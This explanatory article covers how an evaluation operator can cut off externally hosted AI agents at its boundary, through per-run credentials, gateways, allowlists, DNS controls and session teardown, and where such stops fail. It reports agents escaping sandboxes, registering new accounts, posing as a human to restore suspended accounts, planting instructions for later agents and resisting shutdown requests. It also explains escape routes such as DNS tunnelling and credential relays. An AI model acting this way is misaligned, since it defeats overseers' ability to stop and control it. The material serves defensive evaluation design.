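# Stopping third-party AI agents at the boundary of an evaluation environment

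## Who runs the agents in an evaluation, and what does stopping one involve?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running programs, searching files, sending messages and changing records. Companies, government institutes and university groups test agents by setting them tasks in a prepared computing environment and scoring the results. The operator is the organisation that runs this environment and decides when a test must stop. Often the operator does not run the agent. The agent's developer may host it and let the operator reach it over the internet. Another company may supply an agent that prepares data or marks answers, and any of these agents may pass work to another agent hosted elsewhere. These are all third-party agents, meaning that someone other than the operator controls the agent's process, its access to a model or its credentials.

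An operator that wants to stop a third-party agent can refuse it further access to the operator's own machines. Beyond that, it can only ask for the agent to be stopped. The need to do so is likely to arise during tests. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that an agent whose first attempt fails can plan again within the same run, try another tool or delegate, and that evaluators often give it a goal without prescribing a method. If the intended approach does not work, an outside service or another agent may become useful to it. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

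### Model, harness and environment

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. It sends the model the task and the record so far, reads the reply, carries out any action it names, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating a harness and a model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the outcome. Here, "harness" alone means the agent harness.

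The model and the harness can run on different machines and have different owners. For example, a harness on a laptop can call a model in a provider's data centre through an application programming interface (API), identifying itself with a secret key. The data centre then runs inference, the computation that produces the model's reply, and the harness carries out the action from the laptop.

The evaluation environment consists of the machines, services, data and accounts that the operator provides for the test, and the controls around them. It usually includes a sandbox, an isolated space where code can run without affecting anything else. Inspect, a testing toolkit published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it in response to the model's tool calls. According to AISI's *Sandboxing* guide, a tool call runs in the main evaluation process,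 while the shell command or Python code it starts typically runs in the sandbox. Stopping one therefore does not necessarily stop the other.

Lu's diagram shows a second wall around the sandbox. Evaluators may relax safeguards inside the sandbox to see what an agent does without them, and the outer wall must hold even then. The boundary is the outermost set of points at which the operator can allow or refuse traffic, requests and credentials. The diagram places the agents inside the sandbox, which fits a test where the operator runs everything. An agent running on its developer's server is outside both walls, and only its requests come in.

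If an operator draws the boundary around only the agent's container, it can miss a route to the internet through the environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent and the environment run in separate containers (isolated software packages) and exchange messages over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. The agent's container can reach the internet only through a proxy that allows connections to the model service. The environment has no such restriction, and the actions it supports may give the agent internet access.

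### A test that involves three companies

Suppose an operator has built a mock help-desk ticketing service, with invented customers and refunds that move no money. It wants to test agent A, which a vendor hosts. The vendor's server runs A's harness, which calls a model that the vendor rents from a provider. The operator gives A an account on the service and a credential to use it. Anthropic sketches a test much like this, in which the graders check whether the ticket was resolved and the refund processed.

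Agent A opens a ticket about a disputed refund and passes the fraud check to agent B, at a second company. B passes part of that check, a search of payment records, to agent C, at a third. Passing work to another agent, often with permissions attached, is called delegation. Each step is called a hop, so C is two hops from A.

*A Lesson Module for CS 6501 Workshop on Building AI Agents*, a University of Virginia course handout, distinguishes delegation from tool use. A tool just executes what the calling agent has chosen, whereas an agent that receives a task reasons about it and decides how to respond. If agent A delegates a task to agent B, B can bring in agent C without any instruction from A. Agents usually delegate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and that lets agents pass tasks to one another across company lines. The security analysis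 *A2ABreak* (2026) describes "opaque execution" as a central principle of the protocol's design, meaning that agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged data without sharing their reasoning, memory or tools. A may therefore never learn that C exists, and the operator, who is one step further removed, is even less likely to find out.

### What "stop" covers

Stopping A involves five things, and different people control them.

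One way to stop A is to cut off its model inference. The model provider can refuse A's calls, and the vendor can stop making them. The operator can cut off inference only if the calls go through its own account. The harness needs a reply from the model before each new step, so A can't make further decisions without replies, unless the harness can switch to a second model. Any program A has already launched will keep running, because it doesn't need more replies.

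Stopping the harness process is up to whoever administers the machine, here the vendor. Even when an operator runs the harness itself, the harness's routine limits may act with some delay. Inspect can cap the number of model replies in a run, but AISI describes the check as "cooperative", meaning that the software checks the limit once after each completed reply, so the cap cannot interrupt a reply in progress. Killing the process is faster, but again leaves running whatever the process has started elsewhere.

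Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to access services. Revocation means withdrawing a credential so that the services that check it refuse its holder. A credential's issuer can revoke it, so the operator can revoke A's account on the ticketing service. It can't revoke the vendor's key to the model or the token B uses to access the second company's database, because it didn't issue them. Some permissions are leases, which expire at a set time unless the issuer renews them, so they don't need to be revoked. A boundary cut-off is when the operator refuses an agent all further access across the boundary, by whatever means. After a cut-off, A's process may keep running and sending requests across the boundary, but they will all fail.

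Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a 2026 commentary, proposes a "stand-down drill" in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. If a vendor hosts the agent, the operator can check access to its own systems without help, but only the vendor and the companies behind B and C can tell whether A is still doing something elsewhere.

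Stopping an agent also involves settling in-flight operations, which are actions already sent when the stop takes effect. If A submits a refund half a second before the cut-off, the ticketing service has the request and may still complete it. Whoever runs the service that received the operation has to find it and then let it finish, cancel it or reverse it. For the mock service, that is the operator. If A has instead written to a real customer, it has caused an external effect, a change outside the boundary. Lu notes that shutdown may be unable to undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has left.

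Work that an agent has passed to others is the hardest to stop. Lu lists what an agent may leave behind: a task delegated to another agent, an action scheduled for later, a program that runs independently, and saved instructions or altered settings that influence other agents after the run is over. Stopping the agent can even trigger a new task, if a program is set to start one when a regular signal from the agent ceases. In that case, the evaluator has to disable the task before stopping the agent. Lu proposes a shutdown controller that works from protected records of everything each agent has started or delegated, but an operator can keep such records only for what passes through its own environment, which leaves B out of its reach. The vendor, or A itself, can send B a cancellation request, a message asking an agent to stop a task, but it works only if B acts on it. If B doesn't, the second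 company can end B's process, and the third company can end C's. C may still be searching payment records after the vendor has killed A's process and truthfully reported that A has stopped.

### Four arrangements

How much of this lies with the operator depends on who runs what.

| Arrangement | Who can end model inference | Who can end the harness process | Who can withdraw credentials | Who can settle in-flight operations | Who can end work passed on |
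|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator runs the harness and calls a model by API | Operator, by making no more calls; model provider | Operator | Operator, for the environment; operator or provider, for the model key | Operator, inside the environment | Operator, for work that stayed inside the environment |
| The developer hosts the tested agent, which reaches the environment over a network | Developer; its model provider | Developer | Operator, for the environment; other issuers, for everything else | Operator, on its own services; elsewhere, whoever runs the service | Developer, for programs on its machines; otherwise whoever runs the recipient |
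| An outside company's agent supplies data or grades answers | That company; its model provider | That company | Operator, for its datasets, transcripts and scores | Operator, for data and scores being written to its records | That company, for programs on its machines; otherwise whoever runs the recipient |
| An agent brings in a further agent elsewhere | The further agent's host; its model provider | The further agent's host | Operator, where the further agent uses access to the environment; otherwise the issuer | Whoever runs the service that received the request | The further agent's host, then the next host along |

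How an agent is made available often determines which row applies. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite for testing agents on scientific research, sorts agents by openness: code and model weights both public, code public but the model proprietary, closed but accessible through an API, and closed with only a user interface. The categories are meant to show how far others can reproduce a result. They also indicate who controls the agent, since an operator can run public code on its own machines but ordinarily has to use an API-only agent wherever its owner hosts it.

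Agents that support an evaluation, such as graders, deserve the same caution as the agents being tested. Lu warns that they may also behave unsafely, and that an agent's role does not determine how far to trust it. A grader needs to read answers and write scores, so one that goes wrong can corrupt the test result without leaving the environment.

Adding another agent takes only a few lines of configuration. In the agent software that Docker's *A2A Tool* page documents, a "handoff" goes only to agents declared in the same configuration file, and the operator may be able to kill their processes. The A2A tool instead calls an agent at a network address, and the operator cannot kill that agent's process.

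### How tests connect to agents on other machines

Evaluators have practical reasons to test agents where they already run. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that implements A2A once can take part in many benchmarks, whereas custom connections require new integration work for each one. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open platform for agent evaluation, adds that rebuilding an agent to fit a benchmark produces a different agent from the one people use. It reports that a five-month competition using the platform's approach drew 298 judge agents and 467 agents to be tested.

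On AgentBeats, the judge calls the tested agent. In the platform's tutorial, each agent runs as a server with its own web address, and the judge receives the list of addresses and sends out tasks over A2A. The tutorial advises setting timeouts because the agents often run on different machines across the world and one unresponsive agent can stall a whole assessment. A timeout lets the judge stop waiting, but it doesn't stop the tested agent's process. For published leaderboard runs, AgentBeats instead packages the judge and the tested agent as containers and runs both on GitHub's machines. Whoever can cancel that job can therefore stop both harnesses, though the model may still be hosted elsewhere.

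What the tested agent can reach matters as much as where it runs. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around a library for scientific computing. The tested agent may run behind a firewall or in a cloud service. It receives a problem and returns source files, which the evaluator compiles and runs in its own sandbox. To halt a test, the operator ends the programs in its sandbox and accepts no more files. AgentBeats also lets a judge give the tested agent access to an environment, for instance through a remote login or a hosted website. The operator then has to close both the task channel and the access to the environment, because an agent that gets no further tasks may still be logged in.

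In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, the agent calls the environment rather than being called by it. The games can run on a server belonging to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, and agents send it their moves with a key that the foundation issued. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the participant runs the harness and supplies that key along with keys for the model providers, so three different parties run the harness, the model and the environment. Moves count towards a scorecard, and ARC Prize's *Close scorecard* page states that the server rejects further commands that use a scorecard once it is closed. ARC Prize also limits the time a scorecard can stay open to 24 hours. These are scoring rules that were not designed as an emergency stop, and the participant's software can close the scorecard itself. However, the server rejects commands without stopping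 the participant's process, which is how an operator would need a refusal to work.

A third design puts an intermediary between the parties. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes a protocol by which one agent can have another assessed without either exposing a publicly callable address. The requesting agent asks a trusted server for an assessment. The agent under assessment polls the server for tasks, accepts the assessment task, downloads a program, runs it on its own machine and sends back the raw output, from which the server computes a score. The server scores edits to skill files, the text files that instruct an agent, and in particular whether an edit makes the agent more inclined to seek sensitive data. It does not observe conduct on a live service. The trial was also an easy test, because one of the researchers' own agents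 played both parts and the exchange did not cross a boundary between companies.

The same connection pattern would apply to the ticketing test. A would poll the operator's server for its next ticket and post its replies there, so the vendor would not have to open its network to anyone. The operator could withhold tickets or reject replies at any request. But it would have no address to send a stop order to, so the order would have to wait on the server until A's harness polled again.

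## Why can the operator cut off an outside agent only at the boundary?

The operator could not force agent A to stop even if it had an address to send the order to. The reason lies in who controls what in the ticketing test:

1. To force an agent to stop, someone must control a thing that the agent needs in order to continue.
2. The operator controls none of the things that A runs on, which are the vendor's server, the access to a model and A's own code.
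3. The operator does control every resource inside its boundary, including the ticketing service, the invented customer records and the accounts.
4. Therefore, the only stop that the operator can impose alone is to refuse A those resources at the boundary.

A needs a server and a model to run at all, but it needs the ticketing service only to work on these tickets. If the operator refuses it access to the service, A's work on the tickets ends, though A itself may keep running. The operator can also kill any program that A started on the operator's own machines, but this doesn't affect A.

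Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, gives similar advice in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. He recommends that IT teams control their own agents and keep outside agents from reaching their systems. He thinks a universal kill switch is nearly impossible to build today because so many different models and agents are in use, and he compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. The argument about the ticketing test depends instead on who runs A's server, so it would hold even if A were the only agent in existence.

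Lu writes, "Shutdown can only stop activity still under the evaluator's control." Her reason is that an agent in the evaluator's sandbox may already have caused external effects. A vendor-hosted agent such as A is a harder case because its process was outside the operator's control before the test began. Even if the operator instantly shut down everything it runs, A would keep running.

### Enforcing a stop and requesting one

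An operator enforces a stop if the stop takes effect regardless of what the agent and its owner do, and requests one if it depends on either of them acting. Closing A's account on the ticketing service is enforcement, because the service then rejects A's calls no matter what A's model writes. A message telling A to stop is a request, even if the operator words it as a command.

Enforcement is also simpler to get right than a request, which works only if it reaches the agent and the agent accepts it. Lu points out that a network policy can block internet access without any understanding of how the agent plans to complete its task.

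*ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for testing whether agents accept shutdown requests. The method takes existing agent tasks and recordings of agents at work, inserts a shutdown request partway through, and records what the agent does next. Its six scenarios resemble interruptions in real use. The reasons agents give for carrying on include the priority of the task and doubts about the request's authority.

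That doubt is reasonable in an agent like A. Its instructions come from its vendor, while the operator's messages arrive as tickets and replies, which A is supposed to treat as material to work on. Any customer could write "stop all work now" in a ticket, so if A obeyed such lines, anyone able to open a ticket could halt it. *ShutdownMod* adds a mechanism to the harness that makes the request verifiable. It also reports runs without verification, including some in which the request is in the task data. The operator can't add a verification mechanism to A because A's harness belongs to the vendor.

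Even a compliant agent may lose the instruction to stop. The record of a long task can outgrow what a model can take in at once, so some harnesses replace the older parts with a summary. Experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) suggest that shortening the record is not unsafe in itself, but becomes dangerous when the operator's constraints are left out. The paper recommends keeping stopping conditions and limits on authority in a lasting form that compression does not change. A's vendor would have to build that too. The ticketing service's check on A's account works the same way whether or not A's summary still includes the order to stop.

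### A check that every request must pass

Refusal enforces a stop only if A cannot get round it. Computer scientists worked out the conditions for this in the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would use at the same time. Existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users, but they did not adequately protect against a user inside it who could write a program to take over the operating system. A is in a similar position because the operator has given it an account.

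Anderson's remedy is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device. The program's user must have permission for that kind of use, so a user who may only read a file cannot write to it. Anderson requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test. Size mattered because operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate software that large. An operator has the same reason to prefer a few rules at a single boundary to a cut-off spread across dozens of services.

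Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the general design principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so a maintenance login that skips the usual check violates it. The system also needs a dependable way to identify the source of each request. If it stores the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when the permission changes.

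*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The ticketing service could fail in the same way. If it checks A's account only at login and then trusts the open session, A can keep issuing refunds after the operator has closed the account.

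*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) applies complete mediation to AI agents. In its design, an agent proposes operations to a gateway, which decides whether to execute them. The agent may produce incorrect plans or evidence, but it cannot alter the gateway, the policy or the signing keys. This design works only if the gateway alone has the credentials for the target service and network access to it. An agent with its own key and a direct connection can bypass the gateway.

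Refusing A's requests doesn't stop its access if A has another route to the same data. For example, if the ticketing service keeps attachments in rented cloud storage and has given A a storage key, A can go on reading them after the operator closes A's account on the service. Agents can also gain new routes during a run. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection, through which it accepted messages from an attacker's bot. An operator that had listed the agent's connections before the run would have missed this one.

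If the operator suspects a route it cannot find, it can switch off the ticketing service and everything behind it. This cuts off every user, including agents in other tests, and does not affect copies of the data elsewhere.

### What messages cannot guarantee

An operator that cannot enforce a full stop may hope to agree on one with the vendor, but a classic result in computer science limits what such an agreement can achieve. The result concerns the coordinated attack problem, or two generals problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first distributed systems problem to be proved unsolvable.

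Two generals are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but cannot tell whether it arrived, so the second sends back an acknowledgement. The second cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows the first will not attack without it. The first must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

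Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove by induction that no number of messages is enough to coordinate an attack. If no message arrives, the second general never hears of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough but that *k* + 1 would be. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The proof applies even when every message gets through. *Common knowledge revisited* states the consequence that, under any correct protocol for this problem, neither general ever attacks.

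The operator and the vendor face the same difficulty if neither will act without the other. Suppose the operator wants to give A's unfinished refund to a replacement agent at the moment the vendor halts A. If only the operator acts, two agents work on the refund and may pay it twice, and if only the vendor acts, no agent works on it. No exchange of messages can guarantee that they will act together if the link between them can lose messages.

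The proof limits only what can be guaranteed. It allows for a network that loses every message, but real networks usually deliver messages, and repeating a message makes delivery more likely. The operator can still learn that A's process ended if, for example, the vendor truthfully reports that it killed the process at 14:05 and the report arrives. But the report may never arrive, and an operator that waits for it before acting may wait forever. The operator can refuse A at the boundary without waiting for a reply, so it can do that first, put the refund on hold, and assign it to the replacement agent only when the vendor's report arrives.

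A faulty server at the vendor can cause trouble even if the link works. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that when a group of processes must agree on a yes-or-no value without any guarantees about timing, every protocol may run forever without reaching a decision, even if only one process is faulty. Solutions exist for systems with guaranteed timing, which is a reason to put deadlines into any arrangement with a vendor. If the vendor has promised to answer within five minutes and does not, the operator can infer that something is wrong, but still can't tell whether A has stopped.

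### Why silence does not show that A has halted

Suppose the operator closes A's account at 14:00, and the operator's logs show no request from A after 14:01. These logs don't establish that A has stopped. Under Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, a participant knows a fact only if the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to that participant. To know that A has stopped, the operator would have to rule out every other explanation for the lack of requests.

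The operator cannot tell from A's silence whether it has halted. The vendor may have killed A's process, but A could also still be running. It may be waiting for a slow reply from its model or working through records it copied earlier. It may have passed the ticket to B, or its harness may check for new tickets only once an hour. The operator's own firewall may also be discarding A's requests before anything logs them, in which case the cut-off itself caused the silence.

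*Cognitive Admission Control* likewise models a controller whose observations at any given moment correspond to a set of possible states of the outside world, and may not be enough to identify the actual one.

A refused request is better evidence than silence that an agent is still running. If the boundary logs a request that carries A's credential, something with that credential was running when it sent the request. That could be A, or B using a credential that A passed on.

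### Getting more than refusal

The vendor and the model provider can take steps that the operator cannot, but the operator can only ask them to act. The result depends on whether they do and how soon.

A contract can oblige the vendor to act. Reid and colleagues partly treat this as control. They count a vendor that runs an agent for an organisation as deploying it jointly with that organisation, and they say the organisation can have authority over a system without implementing every control itself. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't guarantee that A will stop in the next ten seconds. The vendor may break the contract, or try to keep it and fail, and the operator's legal remedy comes only afterwards.

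Another of their examples includes both kinds of stop. Sales agents on an online marketplace drift into raising prices together. If monitoring of the agents' reasoning reveals this, the sellers must inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents. If it doesn't, the marketplace watches for matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved from trading. The marketplace relies on the sellers to withdraw their agents, but it can suspend the agents without the sellers' cooperation because it is refusing them at its own boundary.

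A contract could also give the operator a stop button. If the button sends a message to the vendor's software, which then kills A, the operator still relies on that software. If the vendor instead gives the operator administrative control of A's server, the operator can kill A's process directly. The argument no longer applies in that case because the operator controls something that A runs on, as it does when A's model calls go through the operator's account.

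A may also obey a request to stop, so the operator has good reason to send one. The operator should refuse access first, because a warning would give A time to finish or hide something. If A polls the operator's server for tickets, the server can include the request in its reply to a rejected poll.

The operator's only remaining way to force A to stop would be to exploit a flaw in the vendor's server and kill A's process from there. That would mean breaking into another company's computer, so no operator can plan to stop a test that way.

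### What refusal achieves and what it leaves alone

Despite these objections, an operator acting alone can ensure that from a given moment no new request from A obtains anything inside the boundary, whatever A or its vendor does. This requires every route into the environment to pass through a check that the operator controls and that runs on every request. The operator must also be able to recognise A's requests or be willing to refuse everyone's. Recognition can fail, for example when a single agent registers under several identities and passes for several agents, as Reid and colleagues describe. Closing one account then leaves the others open.

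The cut-off does not stop A's process, so A can keep working for anyone else who gives it access. It may even treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to finish the ticket, such as asking B, which may have its own account.

The cut-off also does not reach data that A already holds. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation cannot undo a transfer of data to another organisation or control what the recipient's agent does with it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term confinement for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. An operator can attempt confinement if it runs the program on its own machines, but A reads the ticket records on the vendor's server, where the operator cannot confine them. The loss may be small if the customers are invented, but it is more serious if an outside grading agent has received the answers to a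 test that the operator plans to reuse.

Operations in progress and external effects also remain after the cutoff. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) points out that an operation still unfinished when an interaction ends can change the outcome after scoring. If A has changed a record at another company, that company may be able to repair the damage, but the operator cannot.

Lu takes this as a further reason to prevent escape across the outer boundary. Testing a hosted agent requires some data to cross that boundary, so the operator has to decide beforehand what A may read and which of its actions can reach real systems. Using invented customers and refunds that move no money limits the harm A can do before the operator cuts it off.

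## How is an agent's access cut at the boundary?

An operator cuts off an agent by refusing its credential, rejecting its calls, blocking its network traffic and closing its open connections. Doing only one of these usually leaves the agent with some access. For example, a firewall rule that blocks new connections may leave an existing one working for hours.

In the ticketing test, agent A calls into the environment from the vendor's server to read tickets and issue refunds. Calls also go out across the boundary if the operator runs its own agent inside, such as a grader that marks A's refunds and asks agent B, at the second company, about suspicious ones. B may then consult agent C. A's own calls to B go straight from the vendor's server to the second company, so no control at the operator's boundary can stop them.

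### A credential for one run

Before the test, the operator issues A a credential that works for one run and only on the ticketing service. The service checks it on every request. To cut A off, the operator revokes the credential. Other tests continue because no other run uses it. If all of the vendor's agents shared one key, the operator would have to either leave A connected or stop every test involving the vendor. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) likewise recommends short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly.

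If A has passed the credential on to B, withdrawing it stops both, but until then B's requests appear in the logs as A's. The operator can prevent this by tying the credential to a private key that stays on the vendor's server, so a copy won't work elsewhere. B could still send its requests through A. Withdrawal may also take effect late, because some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid.

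### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway is a server that receives every call to the ticketing service, compares it with the rules for that run, and forwards or rejects it. It can let A read its assigned tickets and refund no more than the customer paid, but block A from exporting the customer list. To cut A off, the operator changes one setting, and the gateway rejects all of A's later calls to any internal service.

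*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) uses a check of this kind in a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Before a participant's tool call can change the database, deterministic code checks that the participant holds that tool and that the arguments are admissible. A rejected call changes nothing, which matters in this benchmark because no operation can restore an earlier state. The check is part of an experiment and was not designed for security, but a cut-off must also check each call before it takes effect.

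A gateway can apply only the rules it has, so it will forward a refund that is within the limit and goes to the right customer, even if the customer wasn't owed one. It must also be able to read the calls, so A's encrypted connection must end at the gateway rather than pass through it to the service. Remote logins are harder to check because if A can type commands on one of the operator's machines, one harmless-looking command may start a program that takes thousands of actions inside the environment, none of which pass through the gateway.

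### Network rules and the allowlist

A firewall typically filters traffic by address and port number, without inspecting the contents of a call. Under a default-deny rule, it blocks all traffic except to and from the destinations on an allowlist. An allowlist is more practical than a list of forbidden destinations because nobody can list every place on the internet that an agent might use. Saltzer and Schroeder gave another reason in 1975. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets traffic through and may go unnoticed.

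The grader's allowlist might have two entries, one for its model provider and one for the address where B receives tasks. The operator can cut the grader off from B by deleting the second. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a stricter list for cybersecurity evaluations, which by default permits only one outside connection, to the API of the model under test. It also recommends that the API keys stay outside the environment and that the evaluator verify the configuration before every evaluation.

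An allowlist does not control what an agent does at a permitted destination. Evaluators may allow a code-hosting site such as GitHub so that agents can download tools, but anyone with an account can also publish there. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub containing instructions that later agents found and used. Even the connection to a model provider may allow too much. Some providers offer a web search that runs on their own servers, so an agent with no other internet access can still read web pages unless the operator turns the feature off.

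Deleting B's entry doesn't stop work B has already received. If the grader gave B an address for a late reply, B's answer will arrive as a new incoming call, so the operator has to close that route as well.

### Name resolution

Allowlists are usually written as domain names, but network traffic carries numeric addresses. A server called a resolver uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate names into addresses. An operator that runs its own resolver can set it to answer only for names on the allowlist, so the grader can't look up any others.

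Removing B's name from the resolver is a weak cut-off by itself, because the grader's machine may have stored B's address from an earlier lookup, or the grader may find the address in a document. The operator therefore also needs a firewall rule that blocks the address. But many companies share front-end servers, so a rule that allows one company's address may also allow connections to others. A proxy that reads the requested name and makes the connection itself can allow one company and block the rest.

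DNS lookups can also carry data out. Suppose the grader asks for the address of "card4417.example.net". An ordinary resolver passes the question to whoever runs example.net, who then has the number 4417 and can send data back in the reply. An operator that blocks all web traffic but allows lookups of any name therefore leaves a slow channel open in both directions. A resolver that refuses unlisted names without passing the question on closes this channel.

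### Connections and sessions already open

Programs keep network connections open to reuse them. Many firewalls check the rules only when a connection starts, record it in a table, and then let the rest of its traffic through. If the operator adds a rule against an agent, the firewall will block the agent's next connection but may let the current one continue. To end the current connection, the operator has to remove it from the table or close it at the gateway.

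A login session can outlast the connection it began on. When A logs in, the ticketing service may give it a session token and accept that token on any later connection. The operator should therefore withdraw the credential first, then end every session that A opened with it, and then close the connections. If the operator closes the connections first, A's harness may reconnect.

Good harnesses reconnect automatically because networks are unreliable. Alibaba's *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) describes a framework in which agents rebuild existing applications, in runs that can last 20 hours. Its harness distinguishes a failed tool from a failed connection and can recover from brief session failures. A vendor's harness with the same features could treat a deliberate disconnection as a fault and reconnect.

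### What happens when a check breaks

The gateway may crash, or it may lose contact with the list of withdrawn credentials. A control fails closed if it refuses requests it cannot check, and fails open if it lets them through. In an evaluation, failing open would let an agent regain access by overloading the gateway, though it can make sense for a shop that would rather serve a few bad requests than turn customers away.

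The most dependable way to fail closed is to leave no path around the gateway. If the ticketing service accepts connections only from the gateway, nothing can reach the service when the gateway is down. But if a monitor that reads a copy of the traffic stops, the traffic continues and nobody receives an alert. The operator can fix this by having the monitor send the gateway a regular signal and the gateway suspend the run when the signal stops.

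The drawback of failing closed is that a five-minute fault in the gateway interrupts every test behind it. A refused call may also look like an error by A. The operator should record refusals separately, much as *RECREATIONWORLD* separates tool failures from connection failures, so that a fault at the boundary doesn't lower A's score.

### Keeping the switch out of the agents' reach

Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof also applies to the controls that stop an agent. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, Rodionov (2026) runs coding agents on the ARC-AGI-3 games under a small external controller. The program that submits moves is in the agent's workspace, but the stopping rules are in the controller, which ends a game if, for example, the agent reaches 1,500 actions on one level. The controller checks these rules whenever the agent hands back control.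 That suits a benchmark, but an agent that never did so would never trigger the check. To enforce such a limit, an operator should have the gateway count every call.

In the ticketing test, agents inside the environment are the most likely to reach the switch. A grader with an administrator's account on the gateway could let A back in. The operator should keep the switch on a separate machine, under an account that no agent can use, and set it to accept commands only from named staff and the monitor.

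Hiding the switch from an agent is not enough, because the agent may still work out details of its environment. AISI reported in April 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, identified AISI by name from inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent also inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

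The switch also has to work when the gateway fails. If staff can reach the gateway's control page only through the gateway itself, an overload will lock them out. They need a second route to the page, and they should try it before the test begins.

### Coming back under another name

A cut-off applies to one account, key or address, so an agent can return with another. If anyone can register with the ticketing service, A can open a second account in seconds. Agents in AISI's July incident created new identities and reused accounts others had left behind. After GitHub suspended some of the accounts, one agent posed as a human and appealed to have them restored, according to Herald Corp's *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026).

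Re-entry can also happen by accident, for instance if the vendor's software automatically restarts failed agents and requests a new credential for each. The operator can guard against both by closing registration during the test and giving credentials only to named staff at the vendor. When it cuts A off, it should block everything that belongs to A's run, including any accounts A created. It should then issue no more credentials to that vendor until someone has confirmed the situation by phone, on a number agreed beforehand, because an email from the vendor's address might come from A. Password resets and appeals need the same check.

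A can also get back in through an agent that still has access. If B has its own account on the ticketing service, A can ask B for a customer's record, and B can fetch it and pass it on. The gateway receives only valid requests from B. It might flag B for opening tickets that only A was handling, but B could have a good reason to open them. If the operator can't tell whether it does, it has to suspend B too, along with any of the operator's own agents that could relay messages between A and B. This will probably end the test, but no real customers will be affected if the test uses invented ones.

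### How many actions get through?

A cut-off takes time, and the agent can keep acting until it takes effect. Suppose A takes 2 actions a second. The monitor needs 30 seconds after the first bad action to raise an alert, and the gateway needs another 5 seconds to start refusing. These figures are illustrative. The number of actions that get through is the rate multiplied by the total delay:

2 × (30 + 5) = 70 actions

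Different changes reduce this number by very different amounts.

| Change | Actions a second | Seconds to alert | Seconds to enforcement | Actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| Instant enforcement | 2 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Alert in half the time | 2 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| A slowed to half speed | 1 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Instant alert | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Gateway recognises and rejects the first bad action, and all later ones | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

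A takes 60 of its 70 actions while waiting for the alert, so removing that wait helps far more than speeding up enforcement. Halving A's speed prevents slightly more actions than halving the time to the alert, but it also slows legitimate work. To reduce the total to 10 actions by slowing A alone, the operator would have to limit it to one action every 3.5 seconds.

Checking each action before it takes effect removes the delay, provided the gateway detects the first bad action. Sometimes it can't, because the harm appears only over several calls. A single refund looks ordinary even when it is one of forty to the same bank account. The operator still needs a monitor that covers longer stretches of activity, and the delay before its alert still matters.

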